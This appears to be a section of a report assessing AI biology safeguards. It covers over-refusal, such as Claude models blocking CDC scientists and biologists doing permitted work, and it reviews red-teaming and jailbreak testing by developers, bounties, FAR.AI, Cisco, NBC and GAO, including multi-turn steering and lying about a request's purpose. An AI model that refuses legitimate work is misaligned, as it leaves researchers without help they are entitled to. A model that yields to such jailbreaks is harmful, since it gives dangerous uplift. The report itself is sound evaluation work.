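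Another benchmark, *ABC-Bench* (2026), had more encouraging results. One task was written to hide its harmful purpose, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time. Leading models can evidently notice some hidden dangers, at least when the clues are in the request itself.

### A rare threat among millions of conversations

A large share of the prompts in all these benchmarks are risky, but almost none are in real use, so false alarms matter much more there.

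Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 million conversations include 10 malicious ones, and that a filter catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 9 or 10 malicious conversations and about 100,000 innocent ones, so only about one flag in 10,000 would be correct. If every flag blocked an answer, the filter would disrupt all of those innocent conversations.

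A second stage could check only the flagged conversations. If it catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones, 9 malicious conversations and about 1,000 false alarms remain. At ten minutes each, staff could review them all in about 170 hours. On average, the second stage would miss less than one of the malicious conversations that the first stage caught.

A benchmark the size of BioTIER is far too small to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Even if a model answered all 144 harmless prompts, its true rate of wrong refusals on similar questions could be about 2%. Youden's J isn't sensitive enough either. If the first filter wrongly flagged 1% of innocent conversations instead of 0.1%, its J would fall only from 0.949 to 0.940, but it would raise a million false alarms instead of 100,000. Developers therefore have to measure false alarms on real traffic, as Anthropic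 did for its second-generation classifiers.

The true number of malicious conversations is unknown. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic described five cases involving dual-use biological research, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

### What over-refusal costs

The most serious reported case of over-refusal involves the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Digital Trends, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that during an outbreak of hantavirus, Claude's restrictions got in the way of CDC scientists who were using it on material about a pathogen. The summary doesn't identify the outbreak or say how long the problem lasted. The outbreak may have been the one Fortune (2026) covered in May, on a cruise ship with about two dozen Americans on board. Any delay the restrictions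 caused in the outbreak response could have endangered people's health, but the summary doesn't mention one.

Members of the public had similar trouble that month. In a forum discussion titled *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, one user reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had paused a chat about modelling the spread of hantavirus. The notice said that the filters sometimes stop safe chats, and gave the option of continuing with the older Claude Sonnet 4, which refused only 28.1% of the risky prompts on BioTIER. Falling back to an older model lets legitimate users keep working, but it is safe only if that model isn't capable enough to give dangerous help.

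Biologists who use AI every day also complain about refusals. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware says, "my daily experience is one of frustration". Boyle helped write BioSecBench-Refusal, and LatchBio, which ran the tests on its own platform, would presumably benefit if models refused less. Their measurements are still useful, but what they count as "Routine" deserves some scrutiny.

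The complaints grew when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reported Anthropic's figure that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average is a poor guide to how often biologists were refused, because Anthropic was blocking most questions related to biology work. In Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), the company said that being "overly conservative" had been necessary to release the model safely. Anthropic had earlier explained that it treats biology as a special case because a virus could spread far beyond its first target, and because cheaper equipment and synthetic DNA have made materials easier to obtain.

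In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier with expert advice and retrained the classifier, which produced the 85% cut in blocks. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reports that questions about symptoms and lab results now get through far more often. But Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional research or drug development, which Anthropic plans to support through trusted access. The 85% figure is hard to judge without knowing how many of the blocked questions were harmless and whether any dangerous ones now get through.

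OpenAI has been more reluctant to refuse. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, another summary of the Journal's investigation, reports that OpenAI executives told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. The investigation also found that some ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and biological weapons got step-by-step guides that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts after the users had received the guides.

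## Testing the safeguards under attack: developers and the testers they invite

A model that refuses nearly every direct harmful request may still answer one from someone who keeps trying. Developers therefore pay people and run other AI models to attack their safeguards. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI writes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and that it wants attackers to need considerable time and effort to discover one. The time attackers needed is therefore a more useful test result than whether they succeeded.

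### How to set up an attack

Suppose the company with the school chatbot hires a teacher to try to get the exam answers out of the chatbot, and the teacher fails. That result is reassuring if the teacher had a month, knew the usual tricks and could see which filter had stopped each attempt, but it means very little if the teacher had only an afternoon.

A biologist testing a model's biological safeguards can tell whether an answer is right but may be bad at jailbreaks, while a jailbreak specialist may not be able to tell a dangerous answer from a plausible mistake. To test ChatGPT agent in 2025, OpenAI recruited 16 people with both kinds of skill. Each had a PhD relevant to biosafety and had attacked OpenAI's earlier models.

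Testers may also see more than an ordinary user can. In *black-box* testing they see only the product, while in *grey-box* testing the developer gives them some inside information. The private firms that attacked Astra were told which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, could read OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of ChatGPT agent's monitors.

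Such access makes each hour of testing more productive, which partly compensates for the limited hours a developer can pay for. If testers with inside information find no weaknesses, that is stronger evidence of good safeguards than if outsiders find none, and any weakness they do find would probably have taken an outsider longer to discover.

The testers then need a set of harmful questions and a rule for what counts as success. The ChatGPT agent testers tried to get the highest score they could on a marking scheme based on a route to a weapon, and a subject expert guided the marking. For Astra, OpenAI first checked whether a jailbreak produced content that its policies forbid. If it did, OpenAI checked how much the jailbreak worsened the model's performance, since one that worsens its answers is less dangerous.

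That second check should rarely be a reason to discount an attack from now on. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the most capable Claude models keep most of their ability when jailbroken. Someone who learns of a successful bypass on a recent model should therefore assume the attacker got most of the help the unprotected model could give.

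Testers can attack the whole product or the model alone, and OpenAI does both. In a test of the model alone, using a fixed set of adversarial prompts for the most severe biological requests, Astra refused 98.2% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3%. But OpenAI had instructed other AI models to write prompts that would beat its older models, so the older models were bound to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which suggests that Astra's resistance extends beyond the attacks used in its training. The comparison doesn't measure how well Astra would resist prompts written to beat it.

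OpenAI's second test comes closer to that. The attacker adapts to the model's replies over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attempts allowed. This scoring is fairer because a real attacker can try again after each failure. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers quite different from the ones in its training. Both tests leave out the classifiers that protect the product, so they measure only one layer of the safeguards.

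### What a clean result rules out

The statement "we found no universal jailbreak" is hard to interpret without knowing how long the testers looked. Suppose they find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in *T* hours is:

P(none) = e^(−λT)

This falls to 5% when λT is about 3. At the usual 95% confidence, a clean result therefore rules out only rates above 3/T.

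FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, attacked ChatGPT agent for 40 hours over two weeks. It found three vulnerabilities that got past some of the layers but not all. By the formula, 40 hours without a complete bypass is compatible with a rate of one complete bypass about every 13 hours. The 3,000 hours that attackers spent on Anthropic's first classifiers would rule out a rate higher than one per 1,000 hours, although that version was too strict for ordinary use. The calculation is crude, because testers learn as they go and some are far better than others, but it shows that a few days of testing can establish very little.

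FAR.AI's partial successes also showed that ChatGPT agent's protections depended heavily on monitoring its reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring could defeat much of the system. FAR.AI still concluded that the agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

OpenAI has since trained Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers to try to keep the same attacks from getting past both. To find out whether this worked, testers would have to count how many of the attacks that get past the refusals also get past the classifiers.

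### Attacks by machine

Before Astra's release, OpenAI used automated attackers to replay old jailbreaks, vary them systematically and search for new kinds. One measured part of this work took about 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one A100, a standard AI chip, for 23 years. That figure counts only the computing used to run Astra, not the models attacking it.

Astra resisted the old jailbreaks about as well as before. The search also found new ones that got Astra to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. However, OpenAI gives no separate results for biology in its account of this work. The GPU-hours are good evidence of a serious effort, but they don't show how many biological jailbreaks it found.

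Anthropic has also automated the search for ways around its safeguards, and judged its system at least as good as the participants in its reward programmes. If that is right, a developer could automatically repeat much of the human testing whenever it changes a classifier. A well-funded attacker could also automate the search, though without the developer's access to the safeguards' internals.

### Hired experts and hired novices

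The 16 specialists who attacked ChatGPT agent made 179 submissions, each with one or more conversations. They considered 110 of the submissions unsafe and flagged the other 69 for review, including 25 in which the agent seemed too cautious. Only 16 of the 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk.

OpenAI either patched the weakness behind each of those 16 or decided that the content was allowed, but it didn't publish how many fell into each group, so the number of real failures could be 16 or much lower. Deciding this after the test is risky because a company that wants to release a product has a reason to judge doubtful answers acceptable. It would be better for someone outside the company to judge the doubtful cases.

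OpenAI also tested the kind of people its High threshold describes, using contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology. The contractors spent at least a day getting familiar with ChatGPT agent. They then took two one-hour quizzes about known biological threats, one with the agent and one with only search engines and other ordinary resources. The average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it on one topic, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it on the other.

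OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect and found none, but the study could easily have missed a moderate one. An hour with the agent is also a poor test of what someone could do in the weeks or months of persistent use that OpenAI thinks a real attempt would take. The quiz results are some evidence that a beginner can't get much from the agent quickly, but that was the easiest case for the safeguards.

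Outside experts can find a fault in one safeguard that the other layers hide. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a clear example. On 26 October, about three weeks before the release, OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model, including a version with the biological classifiers switched off. An early version without the classifiers rarely refused requests in a test about evading safety screening, a worse result than GPT-6 Astra's. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

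Every version with full safeguards had refused those requests, so a test of the finished product would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI would have released the product with only one layer blocking the requests, when it had intended two. SecureBio found the problem because it could test the layers separately, and it checked the repair before delivering its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

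However, the repair covered only one benchmark, and a model that refuses the benchmark's requests may still fail against a determined attacker. Infobae reports that in the first tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol resisted attempts to get around their rules less well than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by adjusting what the models refuse, but thezvi thinks this only partly made up for the decline. GPT-6 Astra's good results in September therefore didn't guarantee that its successor would do as well two months later.

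### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays people who report a flaw, so a developer can draw on more attackers than it could hire. The bounty can also continue after release, when it tests the safeguards that users face. OpenAI opened a bounty for ChatGPT agent to researchers it had invited or chosen from applicants. They had to get through a "ladder" of several steps with a single jailbreak strategy.

Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) lists the terms of a later OpenAI bounty, for GPT-5.5. Applicants needed experience in red teaming, security or biosecurity. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July 2026. The first person to pass all five biology questions with one prompt, in a fresh conversation and without setting off the moderation system, would receive $25,000. Partial successes could earn smaller awards.

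Under those terms, the top prize could go unclaimed even if someone had broken the safeguards. A prompt that worked on four of the five questions would miss the top prize, even though it would count as universal in some studies. The bounty also covered only the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, so breaking the safeguards on the ChatGPT website or through the API would not have earned a prize.

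The size of the prize also affects how much effort a bounty attracts. A specialist who expects to need 200 hours and is certain to win $25,000 would earn $125 an hour. With a one-in-ten chance of winning, the expected rate is $12.50. As safeguards improve, a fixed prize therefore attracts less effort from good attackers, and an unclaimed bounty becomes weaker evidence that the safeguards work than it appears. Developers could correct for this by raising the prize or by reporting how many hours participants spent.

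### Government testers

OpenAI gave early versions of ChatGPT agent's safeguards to the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both used biological questions that OpenAI supplied. The UK institute began with the older o3 model and an earlier set of safeguards. Its testers worked over four rounds while OpenAI patched the system, and they identified seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent.

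FAR.AI had found no complete bypass of the same product. The UK testers had more inside information and worked partly on earlier versions, so the results don't conflict. But if OpenAI had invited only FAR.AI, its card would have looked much more reassuring.

OpenAI patched all seven attacks and said it would share the updated system with the institute for further testing. It published the card before that testing had produced any results, so the card doesn't show how hard it would have been to find an eighth attack. The card also gives no count of jailbreaks from CAISI. Experts at both institutes developed some of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues later tried on Claude models, so the missing count doesn't mean that CAISI's testers never succeed.

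The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives the clearest published measure of how much effort it takes to break safeguards. It compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one, roughly 40 times as long. They still found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

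Seven hours to find a jailbreak is a large improvement, and it probably puts the search beyond most beginners, who lack the institute's skill. A well-funded team would still need only a day. A beginner could also copy a jailbreak that someone else had shared, and then the time needed to find it would offer little protection. The figures predate the models of 2026, so they are better evidence of the direction of change than of how long today's safeguards would withstand attack.

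### What OpenAI discloses about biology

The table compares the safeguards sections of two OpenAI cards, published 14 months apart. "Missing" means OpenAI gives no such information for biology in that section.

| | ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacked the safeguards | 16 specialists with PhDs, FAR.AI, the UK institute and CAISI | OpenAI's own team and automated attackers; four private organisations, not named |
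| How long they spent | 40 hours for FAR.AI; missing for the others | Missing in hours of human work; 200,000 GPU-hours for part of the automated testing |
| Universal jailbreaks found | Seven by the UK institute; missing for CAISI | None that met OpenAI's criteria, by the private organisations; missing for OpenAI's own tests |
| Whether OpenAI fixed them | Yes, all seven | Missing |
| Whether anyone retested | Planned; result missing | Old jailbreaks retested with no material decline; missing for any new ones |
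| Result that would have stopped the release | Missing | Missing |

The private organisations' clean result on Astra is encouraging, since they had grey-box access and had worked on OpenAI's models before. But without knowing how many hours they spent testing, outsiders can't apply even the crude formula above. The result also depends on OpenAI's criteria, which the company explains in more detail for cybersecurity than for biology.

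Two other entries in the Astra card could make outside testing of its biological safeguards look more extensive than it was. The UK institute evaluated the model, but the sections OpenAI lists under the institute's name cover alignment and how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI also includes a SecureBio result in its section on red teaming for jailbreaks, but the test, BioTIER, uses direct requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse and answered 95.3% of the benign ones, compared with 66.2% and 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

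### The criticism of 2025 and the cards of 2026

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, objected to what developers were publishing to support their safety claims. A developer can argue that its model lacks dangerous abilities or that it is safe despite having them. Until the spring of 2025, companies relied on the first argument. By that August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their best models might have dangerous biological abilities, so they now needed the second argument, which fails if the safeguards don't work.

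The critic rated the four companies quite differently. OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published reasonable plans and decent evidence that their safeguards were fairly robust, but neither had published a full safety case, and it was unclear whether the safeguards were always on. Google DeepMind had revealed almost nothing, not even that it used classifiers to block harmful answers.

xAI claimed that its model answered no harmful requests by default and 1% under a jailbreak. The critic found this dubious because the model would answer direct questions about making a well-known chemical weapon, but allowed that xAI might have intended narrow safeguards that worked.

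Later evidence supports some of these doubts. Anthropic failed to run its classifiers on contractors' exchanges for eleven months, which was the kind of gap the critic had suspected. In July 2026, xAI's later model, Grok 4.20, answered about a third of the risky requests on BioTIER without any jailbreak. xAI may disagree with SecureBio about which requests a model should refuse, but a third is still far above zero.

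The Astra card partly answers the criticism. In it, OpenAI goes beyond listing filters and explains its reasoning about the threat. To test the safeguards, it built three detailed scenarios with different pathogens and attackers, which it showed to selected outsiders. It also reports where the model got worse, such as refusing harmless biology requests slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

However, OpenAI published less about the results of attacks on biology safeguards for Astra than it had for ChatGPT agent, even though Astra is far more capable. According to the 2025 card, one group worked for 40 hours and another found seven universal attacks. The 2026 card has no comparable figures. One likely reason is that much of the card covers cybersecurity, where Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical.

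OpenAI's explanation is that the card summarises an internal Safeguards Report, parts of which could help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold the jailbreaks and the weak points they exposed, but not the number of hours the testers worked or the number of biological jailbreaks they found, since OpenAI published such numbers in 2025 without apparent harm. Outside assessors can supply some of the missing information in their own reports, although OpenAI first reviews these for confidentiality and accuracy.

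The critic's main charge therefore still applies to OpenAI. OpenAI's two cards can't show whether Anthropic, Google or xAI have become more open. Even a complete card would soon be out of date because, as SecureBio points out, cards show how safeguards performed at launch, not afterwards. For example, no launch report could have shown the jump in Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals between May and July.

The most important omission from both OpenAI cards is the result that would have stopped the release. OpenAI's leadership decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, but readers can't tell what would have changed that decision. OpenAI could, for example, promise to delay a release if specialists with grey-box access found a universal biological jailbreak in less than 100 hours, and to have them try again after each repair. The right number is debatable, and 100 may be far too low for a model close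 to Critical, but with a fixed threshold testers would know how long they had to work and readers would know what a clean result meant.

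## Testing the safeguards under attack: outsiders without an invitation

Anyone with an account can attack a public AI product, and researchers, journalists and government auditors have all done so without being invited. They choose their own questions, set their own definition of failure, and don't need the developer's approval to publish. But they usually can't see which layer stopped an attempt, and many have no biologist to check the answers. Their tests can show convincingly that a safeguard failed, but a test that finds no failure is harder to interpret.

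### FAR.AI's comparison of four developers

In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI, which had attacked ChatGPT agent before its release a year earlier, used one set of attacks to test the leading models of four companies. The team collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, most of them from published research, code repositories and online forums (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). These can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the team tested 1,000 combinations that a program picked at random and 500 that one experienced red teamer put together by hand.

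The team wrote 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Trying every combination on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the team worked in three rounds. To count as a universal jailbreak, a combination had to work on four of eight requests in a domain, then on half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. An answer counted as a success only if three automated graders found that it was helpful and relevant and that it contained enough of the harmful content listed in a marking scheme.

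Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, from SpaceXAI (the successor to xAI), and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The combinations put together by hand produced 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), concentrates on cost. A universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find for Grok and, according to the technical report, about $278 for Gemini. These figures are averages, which the team got by dividing what it spent on random search by the number of jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to make sure that it works, so Timm and colleagues also made a second estimate, roughly:

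cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination

Most of the expense is in testing, because an attacker needs about 103 attempts to be confident that a combination works on 75% of requests. The attacker can save most of that money by first trying each combination on eight requests and dropping those that fail. If one combination in 20 passes, the average is 8 + 0.05 × 95, or about 13 attempts per combination. On this estimate, a universal jailbreak for Grok costs between $102 and $206 in every domain except biology. Both methods assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting the cost to someone starting from nothing.

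Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, since jailbreaks differ in severity. Anthropic attributed its own result to sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not comment.

### Why biology came out differently

The headline costs don't apply to biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four current models. Combinations put together by hand had yielded 10 such jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 but yielded none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as its predecessor, or worse, so SpaceXAI had evidently strengthened its biology safeguards in particular.

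The announcement makes this easy to miss. It says $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". Grok may well have given out some harmful biological information, but the technical report doesn't show that anyone could get it reliably.

The table compares biology with chemistry. The costs are the second kind of estimate, for an attacker who needs one working jailbreak. The last two columns show how often the team's direct requests, made without a jailbreak, were stopped before the model began to answer.

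| Model | Cost, chemistry | Cost, biology | Chemistry requests stopped | Biology requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | 39% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | 1% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | 100% | 100% |

Google stopped nearly all the biology requests but hardly any of the chemistry ones. This fits SecureBio's finding that Google's API filters began to block dangerous biology questions between May and early July. Such a filter probably explains much of Gemini's better result in biology, but other defences are possible. OpenAI stopped only 1% of the chemistry requests this way, and the team still found no universal chemical jailbreak for OpenAI's model.

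The clean results in biology are less reliable than they look in the table, because the automated graders were worse at detecting successful jailbreaks there. Members of FAR.AI's red team checked the graders by labelling 600 responses by hand. In biology, the graders had missed 20 of 60 real jailbreaks, the highest rate in any domain. If they missed a third of the successes on every attack, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would score only 48, or 67%, below the 75% cut-off.

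The misses can't have been spread that evenly, since 10 attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass. But some attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini may have failed to count as universal only because of grader errors. Timm and colleagues argue that such errors don't change how the models rank against each other, which seems right. The errors could still exaggerate the difference between biology and chemistry, where the graders missed 19%.

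The problem is much smaller for Anthropic and OpenAI. The red team also labelled 100 random responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and 100 from GPT-5.5, covering all the domains. After a second review, it found no real jailbreaks among them, so the graders could not have missed any in that sample.

### What a zero rules out

The earlier reasoning about hours of testing without a jailbreak also works for a number of tries. If a share *p* of all the random combinations would work on a model, the chance that *n* independent tries all fail is:

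P(none) = (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1,000 tries, this falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so a clean result rules out only rates above that.

If the true rate were 0.3%, another 1,000 tries would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. FAR.AI's result of zero successes against Claude Fable 5 is therefore compatible with a model that another team would almost certainly break in a test of the same size. In a pool of 100 million combinations, a rate of 0.3% would mean 300,000 working jailbreaks. That figure is an upper limit based on the random search, and the real number could be zero.

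The $14,200 in the table comes from the same reasoning. It is the least an attacker would probably have to spend to find a universal jailbreak by this method, if one exists. The estimate doesn't cover cleverer methods.

The combinations put together by hand provide some further reassurance. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the red teamer's combinations produced universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of random ones, a ratio of about 12. For Gemini the ratio was about 26. If 0.3% of random combinations worked on Fable and the red teamer's were 12 times as likely to work, about 18 of the 500 put together by hand should have worked. None did, so the true rate for random combinations on Fable is probably well below 0.3%. But expertise may help less against a well-defended model, and neither calculation covers techniques outside FAR.AI's collection of 67.

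### Attacks that adapt to the model

The most important techniques outside the collection are adaptive attacks, which use the model's replies to improve the next attempt. Timm and colleagues left them out because each requires a new search against the live model, which is practical for a handful of requests but not for hundreds of requests and 1,500 combinations. A fixed set of attacks also simplifies comparison, since every model gets the same test.

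The omission of adaptive attacks matters most for the models that did best, because fixed attacks tend to stop making progress against strong safeguards, while adaptive ones can be particularly effective there. FAR.AI therefore calls its test a minimum standard. A model that fails lacks defences that other companies already use, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that passing is "not a certificate of safety".

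Human testers can adapt their attacks without a special method. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, that testers took about 5 hours to bypass safeguards against biological misuse and about 10 minutes to bypass those against other harmful content. FAR.AI also found that developers protect biology better than other subjects. But the institute's testers eventually bypassed the safeguards on every system they tested, whereas FAR.AI's fixed attacks never succeeded against Claude or GPT.

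Cisco's July 2026 test also used conversations. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company's researchers got information about biological weapons out of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Success rates reached 88%. Of the uninvited tests with published success rates, this one is the most directly relevant to biology, and it seems at first to contradict FAR.AI's result for Claude and GPT.

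The two results can both be true, because Cisco's researchers gradually steered each conversation around the model's restrictions, while FAR.AI sent prompts written in advance. The tests may also have measured different things. "Information about biological weapons" could mean anything from the history of a state programme to a laboratory procedure, and FAR.AI counted only detailed answers that would help someone carry out a harmful task. The 88% is also the top of a range, not the rate for all three products. To compare it with a developer's own figure, a reader would need to know which model it came from, whether the full product was running, and which answers counted.

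Cisco also sells AI security, and The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* mentions that Cisco absorbed Robust Intelligence, a firm in that business. Cisco therefore benefits when existing safeguards look weak, which is a good reason to want another team to repeat the test. It isn't a reason to dismiss the test, just as OpenAI's interest in selling ChatGPT isn't a reason to dismiss its system cards.

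### Transcripts and an early press test

In April 2026, The New York Times reported on transcripts of experts' conversations with chatbots about biological weapons. Unlike a success rate, transcripts let another specialist judge whether the answers are correct. FAR.AI's graders checked how detailed an answer was but not whether it was right.

However, a few transcripts can't show how often a safeguard fails, because the same alarming answer could come from one conversation in ten or one in ten thousand. An expert might also get answers that a novice would not. Transcripts like these are better evidence of what a model will output than of uplift to the people the lower thresholds describe.

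NBC News had run a more systematic test in October 2025, covering explosives and napalm as well as biological agents. Mediafax's Romanian summary, *NBC News*, gives the results for four OpenAI models. A simple jailbreak worked nearly half the time on o4-mini and GPT-5 mini, two smaller models that people could also use in ChatGPT. It worked 97% of the time on two models whose weights anyone can download. It failed in all 20 attempts on GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship. OpenAI replied that asking for such instructions violates its usage policies and that it keeps improving its protections.

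By the formula above, 20 failures in a row are still consistent with a true success rate as high as about 14%, so NBC's zero for GPT-5 was very weak evidence that the model was safe. But the difference between GPT-5 and the smaller OpenAI models is much too large to be chance, and it shows that results for a company's best-protected model may not hold for its other models. The figures are now out of date because OpenAI has replaced its flagship several times.

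### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, ran the most realistic of these tests, though none of its tests concerned biology. Its investigators tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026 without telling the companies, and GAO released the report on 18 November. According to MeriTalk (2026), the investigators randomly assigned two of the products to a scenario about a mass-casualty explosive device and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid.

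All four products turned down some requests at first. The investigators got around the safeguards and obtained a usable plan from each in less than 12 hours. After consulting experts and visiting sites, GAO judged the plans "largely viable". IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) lists mistakes such as inaccurate maps and a date chosen for an event that wasn't taking place. GAO didn't reveal which product produced which plan.

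In its reply, Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). But it pointed out that GAO had no comparison without AI and so had not measured uplift. It also objected to comparing products that had been tested on different scenarios. GAO agreed that its results couldn't support such comparisons and that it had run too few trials for statistical significance.

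Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI said in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) that it moderates some accounts differently, and that GAO's paid American accounts had a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. This may be a sensible way to reduce over-refusal, but an attacker in the United States could get the same kind of account by paying for a subscription.

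IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI replayed the investigators' requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and generally got more refusals and safer alternatives. FedScoop adds that OpenAI had found three responses that fell short of its policies, and that Astra refused the prompts behind them. The replay is mildly encouraging, but it has the same limitation as FAR.AI's fixed attacks. The investigators wrote their prompts for an older model, and people who met a new refusal would have changed their wording and tried again.

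If the three responses were among the 325, OpenAI considered fewer than 1% of the 325 to be failures. GAO saw a viable attack plan in the same conversations. Both could be right, because investigators can assemble a plan from many answers that each seem acceptable alone. Some of the material also came from outside research and the investigators' own experience, and OpenAI complained that GAO hadn't consistently separated these from ChatGPT's contributions.

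GAO's results are weak evidence of how the same products would handle biology. In FAR.AI's tests, for example, Google stopped almost none of the requests about explosives before the model answered, compared with 99% of those about biology. GAO's results do show that four large companies' general safeguards failed within half a day against a persistent person with an ordinary account. The companies were also slow to react. One suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended.

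### Why outsiders' results look worse

These results seem to conflict with developers' reports, such as the clean result from the private organisations that attacked Astra. One reason is that outsiders often tested older or smaller models. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the models in the GAO tests as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which have newer safeguards, came out later.

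A company can reasonably respond to a jailbreak by saying the model is old if it has withdrawn that model or the model is too weak to be dangerous. That is unconvincing while the model is still available, as Claude Sonnet 4 was in May 2026 to users whose chats the filters had paused. Smaller models usually have less knowledge of biology, so jailbreaking one may help an attacker less, but neither NBC nor GAO tested how much less.

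Some outsiders also test less than the full product. FAR.AI sent its requests through each company's API and graded the text that came back. This tested the API's filters as well as the model, but not whether the company would have closed the account of someone who kept sending such requests. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts in all. A real attacker who sent anywhere near that many would risk being noticed, and the cost formula doesn't account for starting again under a new name. Partial testing doesn't explain the GAO result, because the investigators used the same products as ordinary customers.

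Different definitions of harm probably explain much of the rest. A newspaper may count any answer that sounds dangerous, while OpenAI counts universal jailbreaks that meet its own criteria. Counting textbook information exaggerates the danger, but a strict definition can miss the kind of plan that GAO's investigators assembled from many separate answers.

Anthropic's objection about uplift also applies to the other outsiders' published figures, since none of them includes a comparison with a search engine. GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope.

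That objection is about the harm a bypass causes, though, and doesn't explain why the safeguard failed. Developers would also find it harder to raise in biology than in GAO's scenarios. Anthropic and OpenAI switched on their strict biology safeguards without proof of uplift, so they can't reasonably dismiss a serious bypass because the tester hasn't proved uplift. They can still argue that the particular answers were harmless or wrong, which a biologist could check.

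### The part of the gap that remains

FAR.AI attacked Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without an invitation, using fixed attacks built from techniques that an attacker could assemble from mostly public sources. The biology attacks failed, which supports the companies' claim that their safeguards are much stronger than they were in early 2025. Google's and SpaceXAI's models also did far better in biology than their overall results suggest, although the graders' errors make their clean results less certain.

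It remains unclear how much the results of fixed attacks differ from those of people who adapt. Cisco reports getting through within five turns but doesn't clearly define success, and the clean result on Astra comes without the number of hours spent testing, so neither settles the question. The available evidence fits both a safeguard that stops nearly everyone except specialists and one that a patient amateur could talk their way past, and these would call for very different judgements about the risk.

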